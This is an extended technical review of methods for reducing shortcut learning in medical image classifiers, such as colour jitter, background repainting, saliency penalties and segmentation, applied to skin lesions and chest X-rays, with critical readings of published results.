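Jitter is milder than greyscale conversion because the network still receives colour images in training and in use. In *Data Augmentation for Skin Lesion Analysis* (2018), Perez, Vasconcelos and colleagues compared 13 training schemes on the 2,000 training images of the 2017 ISIC challenge. They trained Inception-v4, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 six times with each scheme and measured the AUC for melanoma on 600 test images from the same challenge. One scheme multiplied saturation, contrast and brightness by random factors between 0.7 and 1.3. Another added hue shifts of up to 36° in either direction.

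Adding the hue shifts improved the AUC for all three networks. Colour is a sign of disease, but shifts of that size don't make brown and blue pigment interchangeable. The brown lesion in the earlier table has a hue of 20°, which jitter could shift to between 344° and 56°. The blue-grey area of the melanoma has a hue of 230°, which could shift to between 194° and 266°. These ranges are far apart, so a network could still tell the pigments apart while becoming less sensitive to a camera's tint.

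However, colour jitter alone did not reliably help. On ResNet-152, both colour schemes did worse than no augmentation when the researchers averaged predictions over 144 crops of each test image. Rotating, cropping and warping the training images gave more consistent improvements.

The best scheme combined colour jitter with random crops, flips, rotation, shearing and scaling. Its AUC was 0.882 with ResNet-152, compared with 0.874 for the top challenge entry, which used nearly five times as many training images. This result doesn't show that colour jitter helped, because no scheme used the same geometric changes without it.

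Some of the benefit came from altering the test images as well as the training images. Perez and colleagues averaged each network's predictions over 64 randomly altered copies of each test image. When they augmented only the training images, accuracy hardly improved, and it fell when there were fewer than 500 of them. Averaging can make predictions steadier without changing which features the network uses.

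Developers have to decide how strong the jitter should be, and *Convolutional Neural Network Committees for Melanoma Classification* (2017) did so by consulting a specialist. Its method finds the three directions in RGB along which the colours of the training images vary most, then shifts the colours along them:

(*R*′, *G*′, *B*′) = (*R*, *G*, *B*) + Σ<sub>k</sub> *a*<sub>k</sub>*λ*<sub>k</sub>**v**<sub>k</sub>.

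Here **v**<sub>k</sub> is one of the directions, *λ*<sub>k</sub> measures how much the colours vary along it, and *a*<sub>k</sub> is a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The specialist looked at increasingly strong shifts and judged that standard deviations above 0.2 produced unnatural images.

An augmented image can look natural even if its label is wrong or the jitter is too weak. According to the same paper, its melanoma images fall into two groups, one with whitish lighting and one with bluish lighting. The specialist did not check whether the colour shifts were large enough to make the two groups overlap.

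### Outlining lesions with few labels

The clearest losses from colour jitter are in segmentation, where the network outlines the lesion instead of naming the disease. French and Mackiewicz trained networks to give consistent answers on altered versions of unlabelled images. They used 50 of the 2,000 training images with labels and the rest without. The table gives the overlap between predicted and correct outlines (intersection over union), with the standard deviation over five runs.

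| Training method | Without colour jitter | With colour jitter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard geometric changes | 71.4% ± 2.3 | 73.6% ± 2.4 |
| Cutout | 68.8% ± 4.3 | 73.7% ± 2.6 |
| CutMix | 74.6% ± 1.0 | 74.5% ± 2.0 |
| VAT | 69.1% ± 1.4 | 61.9% ± 6.7 |
| ICT | 65.5% ± 3.5 | 50.9% ± 7.2 |

Cutout hides part of each image. VAT (virtual adversarial training) adds small disturbances to the pixels, chosen to change the prediction as much as possible. ICT (interpolation consistency training) blends two images and trains the network to give an equally blended answer. A network trained on the 50 labelled images alone scored 67.6%. VAT fell below that score when jitter was added. ICT was already below it without jitter, and adding jitter lowered its score much further.

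The fall of almost 15 points with ICT is hard to interpret because French and Mackiewicz also increased the weight of the consistency term in the loss. They mention no such change for VAT, so its 7-point fall is better evidence against jitter, but the results with jitter varied widely between runs. The 2-point gain with standard geometric changes is small enough to be chance.

The results were very different on everyday photographs. With 106 labelled images from PASCAL VOC, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, adding jitter to the geometric changes raised the overlap from 32.4% to 46.4%. Jitter discourages the model from grouping pixels by colour, which helps here because colour is a poor way to tell a cat from a sofa, though it works much better for separating a brown lesion from pale skin.

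### Images from another source

A test on images from a new source is a better measure of whether a classifier can cope with unfamiliar colours. *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images* (2026) describes such a test. The researchers used a learned model of skin colour to augment or normalise the training images, then trained a ResNet-50 to recognise malignant lesions. The training images came from the DermNet NZ and ISIC collections, and the test images came from Dermatology Atlas.

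Over ten runs, both augmentation and normalisation gave much higher accuracy than training on the original images. The evidence for normalisation is cleaner because its model was not trained on the test images. The colour model for augmentation was trained on both the training and test images, though without their labels, so it could reproduce the colours of the test images. A hospital preparing for an unknown camera wouldn't have images from that camera to train on.

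New sources aren't always available, so researchers also simulate them. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) adds artificial faults, at five levels of severity, to the test images of 12 medical collections. The faults for skin images include noise, blur, black corners, stray characters, and higher or lower brightness and contrast. They don't include changes in hue or saturation, so the benchmark doesn't test how well a skin classifier works on images from a camera that adds a yellow tint.

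The researchers then trained a ResNet-18 on images with the same kinds of faults, applying one fault or none at random to each image. For skin images, 4 of the 16 options changed brightness or contrast, so only about a quarter of the training images had altered colours. The table shows how much training with faults raised the AUC on the faulty test images. RandAugment is a general-purpose method that randomly changes images, including their colour and brightness.

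| Collection | AUC without augmentation | RandAugment | Faults of other types | Faults of all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.781 | +0.041 | +0.068 | +0.163 |
| Stained tissue | 0.925 | +0.043 | +0.032 | +0.072 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.662 | +0.032 | +0.047 | +0.101 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.841 | +0.039 | +0.040 | +0.092 |

For the column on faults of other types, Di Salvo and colleagues divided the faults into five types, including colour, and always tested on a type absent from training. The average gain was less than half that from training on every type, and practically the same as with RandAugment. Training on simulated faults therefore helps most when the developer has correctly predicted what will go wrong. These results combine all the faults, so the gain from varying colour alone is unknown. They also cover only faulty images, so it is unclear whether the augmentation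 worsened performance on normal ones.

Histology is a useful comparison because much of the colour comes from the staining recipe. The faults for stained tissue therefore include changes in saturation as well as brightness and contrast. Augmentation brought smaller gains than for skin, perhaps because the network already had an AUC of 0.925 without it. Di Salvo and colleagues also cite *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, where targeted augmentation did better than generic methods on real shifts between tissue images.

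Sensitivity to colour also depends on the design of the network. Di Salvo and colleagues found that, under the simulated colour faults, a ResNet-50 made 48% more errors than AlexNet, a much older network, while a vision transformer made 20% fewer. A network that is accurate on normal images can still be sensitive to colour. In *MedMamba* (2024), a change in colour temperature, the shift between warm and cool light, reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on the newer Mamba design from 98.4% to 95.1% on blood cells, tripling its error rate.

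None of these experiments tested a dermatology foundation model, a large network pretrained on many kinds of skin image and then adapted to particular tasks. Its training data may cover more cameras and skin tones than ISIC alone. But if a tint repeatedly appeared with a diagnosis in that data, the larger collection would not by itself remove the shortcut.

### A test on X-rays without brightness changes

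Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study of augmentation and shortcuts in this area, *Drop the shortcuts*. They used 194,359 chest X-rays from 44,953 patients in MIMIC-CXR to test whether augmentation would make it harder for a network to recognise race, age and sex. They rotated images by up to 90°, sheared them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and applied a fisheye distortion, but didn't vary colour or brightness. The table gives the AUC for recognising several groups.

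| Group | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.937 | 0.712 |
| Black | 0.954 | 0.826 |
| White | 0.950 | 0.821 |
| Aged 60 to 80 | 0.795 | 0.581 |
| Sex | 0.992 | 0.986 |

These figures exaggerate how much augmentation changed what the networks learned, because the researchers distorted the test images too. To avoid part of this problem, they also predicted race, age and sex from the internal features of a frozen disease network, as Banerjee and colleagues had done for race. These predictions were less accurate when the disease network had been trained with augmentation, so it had encoded less information about the patients' demographic groups.

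The effect on diagnosis was much less certain. Across ten radiological findings, the average gap in error rates between racial groups fell from 0.055 to 0.052, which the abstract reports as a reduction of 5.45%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap almost entirely (0.010 to 0.100 and 0.007 to 0.097), so the difference could easily be noise. The gap in AUC narrowed for race but widened for age, from 0.114 to 0.125, and for sex, from 0.010 to 0.014. Overall AUC for the findings fell slightly, from 0.744 to 0.724.

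Improvements were larger on brain scans. For example, the gap in error rates between age groups shrank by 53% when the network diagnosed Alzheimer's disease. But the test set contained only 243 scans, and the full collection of 1,195 scans came from 272 patients, so one patient could affect several results.

Wang and colleagues equalised the histogram of every X-ray before training, which removes most differences in the overall distribution of greys. The networks trained without augmentation still recognised race with an AUC of about 0.95. Those differences therefore can't be the main source of information about race, and random changes to overall brightness probably wouldn't have removed that information either.

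The attribution maps also changed. For one patient with consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the original network's map highlighted areas outside the lungs, while the retrained network's map highlighted the abnormality. Averaged maps were also less concentrated on certain regions after augmentation. However, the researchers averaged maps only from images on which the original network recognised the patient's demographic group and the retrained one failed, so the averages describe cases where the method had worked. Unlike colour jitter, geometric changes also prevent a network from relying on fixed positions in the frame.

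### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test images. If the test set has the same link between tint and diagnosis as the training set, a network that stops using the tint will score lower even if it has become safer. In the earlier example based on Alavi's linear model, randomising the tint lowers accuracy from 98% to 92% on images like those in training, but raises it at a clinic where the tint is usually misleading. Perez and colleagues tested only on images from the challenge that supplied their training data, so they could have missed a benefit of this kind.

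Removing colour can also reduce accuracy on images from a new source. The greyscale ResNet-152 did almost as well as the original on ISIC images but far worse on images from Modena. Whether ignoring colour helps on a new source depends on how much of the discarded colour was misleading.

That proportion varies with the task. Colour separates a lesion from the surrounding skin, but it doesn't separate one household object from another. Colour helped doctors recognise haemangiomas but made little clear difference overall, so an average over several diagnoses can hide a large loss of accuracy in one of them. A developer would need to check accuracy separately for each diagnosis that depends on redness or blue-grey pigment.

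The effect of jitter strength is harder to assess. Perez and colleagues found that hue shifts of up to 36° helped, but they didn't try larger ones. French and Mackiewicz only switched hue shifts on or off, which made no difference to the losses with VAT and ICT. Neither study increased the strength in steps to find where jitter starts to harm diagnosis. Stronger jitter also wouldn't remove cues that don't depend on colour, such as the texture and framing outside the eardrum that may have helped the otoscopy networks despite jitter in training.

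## Methods that change colour but protect the diagnostic region

Colour jitter recolours a lesion together with everything around it, so strong jitter can destroy diagnostic colour, but weak jitter can leave a camera's tint detectable. Newer methods try to avoid this trade-off by preserving the lesion's pixels, the network's attribution map, an outline of the lesion, or the image's structure apart from its overall colour, while the rest of the image changes.

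### Keeping the lesion and repainting the skin

Attia and Mukherjee call their method CAMEO. It replaces the skin around a lesion with synthetic skin of another tone, so that skin tone no longer predicts the diagnosis. They first trained an ordinary classifier on 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions from HAM10000. The outlines of the lesions come from that classifier's attribution maps, so nobody has to draw them. The method has four steps:

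1. Draw two attribution maps of each training image, one with Integrated Gradients and one with GradCAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. As a stability check, add noise too faint to see and measure how much a Grad-CAM map changes.
2. Set both maps to zero in the top right corner, where HAM10000 images often show a ruler, and average them. Keep the highest-scoring 40% of pixels, discard the margins of the frame and any stray fragments, and slightly enlarge the remaining area. This is the lesion mask.
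3. Copy the pixels inside the mask into a new image. Fill the rest with textured synthetic skin in one of the six Fitzpatrick tones and blend the boundary.
4. Train a new classifier on the original and repainted images of both classes.

The stability check affects how many repainted copies an image gets. If the average SSIM between the original map and the noisy ones is below 0.7, the software makes two copies in tones from the whole scale, instead of one in a tone close to the original. The average was below 0.7 for 24.8% of the 3,000 images examined. Attia and Mukherjee consider the check essential because an unreliable map could lead the software to repaint the wrong area. But a stable map can still mark a ruler. An earlier version of the method without the check also did equally well on repainted test images, although it used different training data too.

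In 52% of the images, more than 40% of the map's total score lay near the border. The mask excludes the outer margins whatever the map shows, so part of its accuracy comes from assuming that lesions are near the centre.

The table compares the ordinary classifier to the one trained with CAMEO. For the first two rows, Attia and Mukherjee placed 150 lesions on backgrounds of six tones.

| Measure | Ordinary classifier | CAMEO |
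|---|---|---|
| Predictions that flip when the background changes | 19.8% | 5.4% |
| Average range of melanoma probability across the tones | 0.250 | 0.123 |
| Map similarity (SSIM) before and after a change to a dark background | 0.720 | 0.842 |
| Share of map energy inside the lesion, unaltered images | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy on unaltered HAM10000 images | 0.848 | 0.836 |
| Accuracy on real images of dark skin | 0.640 | 0.660 |

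Flips fell sharply with CAMEO. In one example, darkening the background raised the ordinary classifier's melanoma probability for a benign lesion from 0.46 to 0.90, while CAMEO's stayed at 0.09. However, the test images came from the same masks and the same kind of synthetic skin as the training images, so the network may have learned to ignore this synthetic skin but not real skin.

CAMEO's maps changed less when the background changed, which Attia and Mukherjee describe as attention staying on the lesion. But on unaltered images, less of the maps' energy was inside the lesion than before. The study doesn't show where the rest of the energy went.

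### Which part of CAMEO matters

Attia and Mukherjee trained several other classifiers to find out what caused the improvement. The table gives accuracy on 342 test images before and after repainting. The figures for the ordinary classifier are averages of five runs, and the others come from single runs. CAMEO averaged 0.815 on repainted images over five runs and beat the ordinary classifier in every run.

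| Training method | Original images | Repainted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.827 | 0.745 |
| CAMEO | 0.836 | 0.810 |
| Random backgrounds that don't imitate skin tones | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Penalty for retaining information about border brightness | 0.833 | 0.734 |
| Colour jitter inside the lesion only | 0.798 | 0.792 |
| Backgrounds of one flat colour | 0.787 | 0.564 |

Random backgrounds worked as well as realistic skin tones, so Attia and Mukherjee conclude that varying the background matters more than the choice of colours. Flat backgrounds failed badly, and they think this is because the constant colour gave the network a new shortcut. A related explanation is that only the final version of CAMEO repainted both classes equally. If the earlier version repainted mainly melanomas, an artificial background would itself have predicted melanoma.

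The result for jitter inside the lesion is harder to interpret. Attia and Mukherjee treat it as evidence that changing the lesion is no substitute for changing the background. Yet the jitter classifier's accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points when they repainted the test images, compared with 2.6 points for CAMEO. The difference between 0.792 and 0.810 is also only six images. The jitter classifier was trained on the full, imbalanced training set, so some of its stability may have come from the additional data. None of the controls applied ordinary colour jitter to the whole image, so it is unclear whether CAMEO is better than this usual remedy.

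### Real images of dark skin

A better test of whether CAMEO helps patients with dark skin is a set of 100 real images from the ISIC archive, half of them melanomas. CAMEO classified 66 correctly and the ordinary classifier 64. A classifier trained on all 6,998 available images, most of them not melanomas, without repainting classified 82 correctly. On this small set, keeping more real images helped far more than repainting the background.

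The researchers also separated the 63 images whose internal features resembled those of the training images from the 37 whose features did not. On the familiar images, the ordinary classifier was right 51 times and CAMEO 50 times, but the AUC fell from 0.796 for the ordinary classifier to 0.676 for CAMEO. On the unfamiliar images, the implied totals are 13 correct for the ordinary classifier and 16 for CAMEO, both worse than guessing. Attia and Mukherjee argue that it is unfair to penalise a model for images so unlike its training data, but a clinic would still have to diagnose those patients.

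Inaccurate masks may limit the method. Compared with 2,332 outlines drawn by dermatologists, the masks had an average intersection over union of 0.42. At that score, a mask with the same area as the lesion would cover about 59% of it. The software would paint over the other 41%, which could remove a sign of melanoma and produce a false accept. A mask that covered the whole lesion would be about 2.4 times its size and would preserve a wide ring of the original skin. The enlargement in step 2 makes the software less likely to paint over part of the lesion but more likely to preserve the skin around it.

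A simple brightness cut-off, which labels the darker pixels as lesion, did better, with an overlap of 0.55. Attia and Mukherjee expect it to fail on dark skin, where lesions stand out less, but they did not test this. They also tried to use colour to group the HAM10000 test images by skin tone, but gave up because shadows, hair and pigment in the lesion made many images look dark.

Even with a perfect mask, the new images would not be fully realistic, because changing the skin colour can change the contrast between lesion and skin, which is useful evidence for a diagnosis. For example, the brown lesion from the earlier table, (120, 80, 60), has a grey value of 90. On dark synthetic skin of (75, 50, 40), with a grey value of 56, it would be lighter than its surroundings, whereas pigmented moles are usually darker than the skin around them.

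### Keeping the attribution map

Another group of methods aims at attention preservation, which means keeping the attended region the same when an image changes. Al-afandi, Magyar and Horváth (2022), in *Saliency Map Based Data Augmentation*, do this with an extra term in the loss function. The software draws a map *S* of the original image *x* and another of its augmented copy *T*(*x*). It then reverses any rotation or other movement in the second map and calculates the mean squared difference:

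*L*<sub>map</sub> = mean of [*S*(*x*) − *T*⁻¹(*S*(*T*(*x*)))]².

A colour change doesn't move anything, so the two maps need no realignment. The total loss is

*L* = *αL*<sub>class</sub> + *βL*<sub>map</sub> + *γL*<sub>features</sub>,

where *L*<sub>class</sub> is the usual loss for both images, *L*<sub>features</sub> is an optional penalty for differences in the network's internal features, and the Greek letters set the weight of each term.

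Al-afandi and colleagues tested the penalty on everyday photographs and pictures of house numbers. With random cropping and colour jitter, it raised accuracy for both networks on all three datasets. Five of the six gains were between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points, and the sixth was 4.4. When contrast equalisation was the only augmentation, accuracy fell slightly on both datasets tested. Each training step took seven to nine times as long, because it included computing the maps and adjusting the weights to make them agree.

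These results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the maps marked the right objects. The maps were plain gradients, which were among the least stable under colour changes in Tětková and Hansen's tests. Part of the penalty's effect may have been to reduce noise in the maps without changing which objects the network relied on.

In medical images, the penalty could favour a shortcut. Suppose one network relies entirely on a ruler, so its map is stable under colour jitter and its penalty is 0. Another relies 60% on a melanoma's blue-grey pigment and 40% on its border. If jitter turns the pigment brown, this second network may rely entirely on the border for the altered copy. Each region's score then changes by 0.6, giving a penalty of 0.36. The loss would therefore push training towards the network that relies on the ruler, even though the other network's map should change when the diagnostic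 colour is lost.

*MedDiffuseMix* instead uses attribution maps to choose which parts of a training image to alter. A guidance classifier, trained in advance, supplies a Grad-CAM map for each of two images with the same label. The software finds the areas that score low on both maps and blends the images there:

*x*<sub>new</sub> = (1 − *αM*) *x*₁ + *αM* *x*₂.

The mask *M* is close to 1 in the shared low-scoring areas and 0 elsewhere, and *α* sets the strength of the blend. A diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step, then makes the blended area look more natural. Finally, the guidance classifier produces a map of the new image. If the average score in the originally high-scoring region has fallen below a threshold, the software lowers *α* and repeats the process.

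The researchers tested the method with five types of network on two collections of X-rays and two of stained tissue. It was the most accurate method in all 20 combinations, by between 1.4 and 1.9 percentage points. For pneumonia, an EfficientNet-B4 reached 91.2% with this method, compared with 89.6% with the next best method and 88.0% with standard augmentation. The researchers report no test with a reversed shortcut, and they acknowledge that the method still needs testing across hospitals. The higher accuracy could therefore come from better use of signs of disease, better use of a shortcut, or both.

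If the guidance classifier relies on a ruler, its map marks the ruler as important. The software then protects the ruler from blending and weakens any edit that shifts the map away from it. The paper notes that the guidance classifier may give unstable or biased maps, but the final check uses maps from the same classifier, so it can't detect this error.

Blending two images with the same label can also leave the link between tint and diagnosis intact, even if it makes individual images more varied. In the two-clinic example, 89% of malignant images and 18% of benign ones are yellow. When the software gives a malignant image the background of another malignant image, that background is still yellow 89% of the time. CAMEO avoids this problem because its synthetic skin tones don't depend on the label.

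### Repainting outside an outline

If attribution maps are unreliable, developers can use an outline of the diagnostic region from another source, such as a doctor or a segmentation network trained on doctors' outlines. *MaskMedPaint* (Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi, 2024) uses such outlines to adapt training images to a new hospital. It further trains Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, first on labelled skin images and then on about 100 unlabelled images from the new hospital with the lesions erased, so that the model learns the new backgrounds. To make a training image, the model keeps the outlined lesion and repaints everything around it in the new style.

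Nauta and colleagues only removed calibration patches from their training images, but MaskMedPaint can also add objects. Jin and colleagues tested MaskMedPaint on ISIC images in which every malignant lesion had a ruler and no benign lesion did. The table shows accuracy on new images with that pattern and on images with the opposite pattern.

| Training method | Rulers beside malignant lesions | Rulers beside benign lesions |
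|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.930 | 0.146 |
| CutMix | 0.925 | 0.147 |
| Area outside the lesion hidden | 0.671 | 0.385 |
| MaskMedPaint | 0.746 | 0.344 |
| Real images with both patterns | 0.628 | 0.742 |

MaskMedPaint more than doubled accuracy on the opposite pattern, but only to 0.344, which is worse than guessing, so misleading evidence still influenced the classifier. Hiding everything outside the lesion did about as well, with an accuracy of 0.385, and requires no generated images, but this is also below chance. Rulers that cross the lesion would still be visible, which might explain part of the remaining error.

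Jin and colleagues' count of the rulers helps explain the result for MaskMedPaint. The software added rulers to 39.3% of the benign images and removed them from 46.9% of the malignant ones, leaving them in 53.1%. If the classifier trained on equal numbers of original and repainted images, about 77% of malignant images and 20% of benign ones would still have a ruler. The remaining difference in the repainted images may arise because the text instruction included the diagnosis. The diffusion model had learned the word "malignant" from images that always had rulers, so it might paint them more often beside malignant lesions.

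The outline was necessary because versions of the method that could redraw the whole image failed to remove the reliance on rulers. Jin and colleagues warn that the method may also fail if the shortcut overlaps the protected area, as a camera's tint on the lesion does. With only 10 to 20 images from the new source, the diffusion model tended to memorise them. In a similar experiment on photographs of birds, 2,500 generated images helped about as much as 100 real ones, and the researchers recommend collecting real images wherever possible.

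They also adapted chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR to the style of a collection from the US National Institutes of Health. The AUC on that collection rose from 0.490 to 0.546. This was the best result among the methods compared, but it is too close to chance to be useful for diagnosis.

### Hiding everything except the lesion

Segmentation before classification is simpler than repainting. One network outlines the lesion, software removes the surrounding skin, and a second network classifies what remains. Unlike augmentation, segmentation is required for every new patient's image as well as for the training images.

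In *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*, Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 networks to distinguish melanomas from benign moles, with and without this step. They trained some on HAM10000 and others on the 2017 ISIC challenge images, and repeated each training run five times. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Test images | HAM10000, whole image | HAM10000, lesion only | ISIC, whole image | ISIC, lesion only |
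|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as training | 89.4 | 87.6 | 80.0 | 77.1 |
| The other of the two collections | 58.9 | 61.0 | 76.5 | 74.1 |
| Portuguese hospital | 63.2 | 84.4 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| German hospitals | 75.7 | 71.1 | 74.6 | 68.7 |
| All test images | 66.7 | 75.6 | 78.3 | 77.4 |

The overall gain for HAM10000 comes almost entirely from the Portuguese images, most of which have black corners. The networks trained on whole HAM10000 images misclassified most of the benign moles in that group as melanomas. When Maron and colleagues cropped off the corners but left the rest of the skin, balanced accuracy rose from 63.2% to 79.6%. Much of the benefit of segmentation therefore probably came from removing the black corners, although cropping also changed the resolution and may have cut off parts of some lesions.

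On images from the German hospitals, segmentation lowered accuracy for both training sets. Maron and colleagues suspect that the outlines were poor, but they had no expert outlines to check them against. Segmentation may also have removed useful evidence in the surrounding skin. They point out that extra blood vessels and sun damage around a lesion are associated with a higher risk of cancer.

Segmentation can also introduce a shortcut. Maron and colleagues replaced the software's outlines of the Portuguese lesions with a dermatologist's, which should have been at least as good, but accuracy fell from 84.4% to 82.0% for the HAM10000 networks and from 86.4% to 76.1% for the ISIC networks. They suggest that the networks had adapted to details of the software's outlines, such as smooth edges or a particular width of surrounding skin. This doesn't prove that the networks used the style of outline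 to predict melanoma, but it shows that apparently harmless changes to the mask could affect a diagnosis.

### Penalising reliance on a marked area

A developer who knows where a shortcut is can also leave the images unchanged and penalise the network for using it. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) proposes a loss of the form

*L* = *L*<sub>prediction</sub> + *λL*<sub>explanation</sub>,

where *L*<sub>explanation</sub> measures the difference between the network's explanation and one that a person has supplied. The number *λ* sets how much this matters compared with a correct prediction. For a calibration patch, the person could mark its pixels and specify that their contribution should be zero.

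Suppose one network relies on the patch, which contributes 2 units to its output, and has a prediction loss of 0.10. Another network ignores the patch and has a prediction loss of 0.30. If the explanation loss equals the size of the patch's contribution and *λ* is 0.2, the first network's total loss is 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50, so training favours the second. If *λ* is 0.05, the first network's total is only 0.20, and training still favours the network that uses the patch. To discourage the shortcut, the penalty has to be larger than the 0.20 reduction in prediction loss that comes from using the patch.

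The method uses contextual decomposition to estimate how much a chosen group of features contributes to the output. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) explains that the method can also penalise interactions between features, which could help if a patch influences the diagnosis mainly in combination with other features.

Unlike the map penalty of Al-afandi and colleagues, this approach can penalise a network's first explanation when it is wrong. It still requires someone to know about the shortcut and mark it. It also assumes that the explanation is faithful to the network. If the explanation method misses some of the ways a network uses the patch, training can reduce the penalty without removing the shortcut. A penalty on location alone also cannot stop a network from relying on a tint in the lesion, because penalising those pixels would also discourage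 the use of pigment and border.

### Separating overall colour from structure

*Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images* describes a way to recolour a lesion and its surrounding skin together. One network compresses the colours of an image into a short code, and another reconstructs the image from that code and a colourless copy. Because the code can hold little information, it tends to learn the overall colour during training, while the colourless copy supplies the shapes. Replacing the code with one from another image should change the colour without moving or adding structures.

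An ordinary greyscale copy would still show how dark the skin was, so the second network could work without getting that information from the code. The researchers therefore varied the conversion at random during training, so that the same pixel could become a lighter or darker grey each time, although brighter colours still usually produced brighter greys. When they used ordinary greyscale instead, changing the code had much less effect on skin darkness.

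A single code for the whole image can't describe a small scar or ink mark accurately, and the new image may lose its colour. To prevent this, the software first measures the reconstruction error *e* at each pixel, which is the difference between the original image and its reconstruction with the original code. It then rejects a share *w* of any colour change:

*w* = [max(*e* − 0.1, 0) / 0.9]².

A reconstruction error of 0.1 or less blocks none of the colour change, an error of 0.2 blocks about 1%, and an error of 0.55 blocks 25%. The step therefore protects marks that the model reconstructs very badly much more than marks it reconstructs with small errors, which could include a faint blue-grey area in a melanoma.

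The step reduced changes to the lesions overall. LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, averaged 0.011 inside the lesion with the step and 0.045 without it. But a small average difference in appearance doesn't show that every diagnostic colour was preserved.

In the classification test described earlier, a classifier trained on images with colour codes borrowed from the test collection was 77.2% accurate. Normalisation, which gave every image the average code of the training images, reached 76.4%, and an earlier method based on style transfer reached 76.1%. The standard deviations were between 1.4 and 3.6 percentage points, so the new method's lead over the earlier one could be due to chance. Normalisation with ordinary greyscale copies reached only 72.2%, which supports using random conversions.

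The colour code applies to the lesion as well as the skin, so the method can remove a camera's tint from both. But it can't always distinguish that tint from disease. The researchers photographed skin under different lighting, with different camera settings and at different temperatures. Temperature alters the skin's blood supply, and the model captured this change as well as the effects of lighting and camera settings. Normalisation could therefore remove the redness of a rash that filled the picture, as Gray World could.

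### Removing shortcuts from X-rays without creating new ones

In radiology, shortcuts can come from brightness and image processing as well as visible objects. *SilverLining* (2026) treats both spatial shortcuts, such as markers that show the left or right side of the body, and spectral ones, such as a scanner's characteristic noise, before the classifier is trained. The main risk is that removing a shortcut can leave a trace that itself predicts the label, as inpainting only benign images could have done in the study by Nauta and colleagues. The method therefore applies the same pattern of corrections to every class.

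For spatial shortcuts, a detection network scores small patches of the images, and the software masks the highest-scoring ones. The *Supplementary Material for SilverLining* shows that performance depends on how many patches the software masks. On one set of pneumonia X-rays, masking 0.8% of the patches gave an AUC of 0.930. Masking 3.1% lowered it to 0.907, probably because the software also removed signs of disease. Masking 0.2% gave 0.879, probably because too much of the shortcut remained.

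For spectral shortcuts, the software uses a Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. Long waves represent broad areas of light and dark, short waves represent fine detail, and a separate component represents average brightness. The software replaces part of the suspicious components with those of a reference image without the shortcut. In one demonstration, the researchers brightened normal X-rays and darkened those with pneumonia. The detection network responded mainly to the average-brightness component, and the correction brought the two groups closer in brightness.

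The description of this step is incomplete. The standard setting keeps 95% of the original component and takes 5% from the reference. If the software blended average brightness in those proportions, a gap of 40 grey levels between an image and its reference would shrink only to 38. It is hard to see how such a small change would remove a brightness shortcut. The supplement is also inconsistent about whether the reference image has the same label as the image being corrected.

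A comparison with ordinary jitter used small pictures of animals, with a shortcut planted in 95% of the training images and none of the test images. The table gives the AUC for each type of shortcut.

| Training method | Spatial | Spectral | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Colour jitter | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Brightness jitter | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| SilverLining's corrections | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

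Brightness jitter helped most against the spectral shortcut but didn't help against the spatial one, as expected, because it changes the whole image without hiding any objects. SilverLining did better in every column, but it had access to training images known to be free of the shortcut. On chest X-rays from different hospitals, its corrections raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.77. These X-rays are a more realistic test than a planted shortcut, but the overall gain doesn't separate the effect of correcting brightness from that of removing objects.

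### What each method requires

Methods that don't require developers to draw outlines may instead require them to trust a map or, if they don't trust maps, to obtain images from the new hospital.

| Method | What it needs | What it protects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaint the skin with synthetic tones | Reliable attribution maps | Pixels inside the estimated lesion | The mask misses part of the lesion, or keeps a shortcut |
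| Penalise changes in the map | Much more computing time in training | Agreement between two maps | A steady shortcut receives no penalty |
| Blend low-scoring areas | A trustworthy guidance classifier | High-scoring areas | The map marks a shortcut, or the borrowed background also predicts the label |
| Repaint outside an outline | Outlines and about 100 images from the new source | Pixels inside the outline | The generated background keeps the old link |
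| Hide everything outside the lesion | An outline for every new patient | The lesion's visible pixels | The style of the outline matters, or the surrounding skin was useful |
| Penalise a marked area | Knowledge of where the shortcut is | Evidence outside the marked area | The explanation misses how the network uses the shortcut |
| Replace the colour code | Unlabelled images to train the colour model | Shapes and some local colours | The model treats a sign of disease as overall colour |
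| Mask patches and blend waves in X-rays | Images known to be free of the shortcut | Patches and waves with low shortcut scores | It removes too much, too little or the wrong component |

Among the methods for skin images, only the colour code is designed to change a camera's tint on the lesion. Repainting or hiding the background leaves that tint in place. A developer could add mild colour jitter inside the lesion, but this risks altering its pigment. Attia and Mukherjee tried this combination in an earlier version of CAMEO. Accuracy on repainted images was 0.792 with the added jitter and 0.810 without it, again a difference of six images. Their test changed only the background, so it could not show whether the jitter made the classifier less sensitive to a tint on the lesion.
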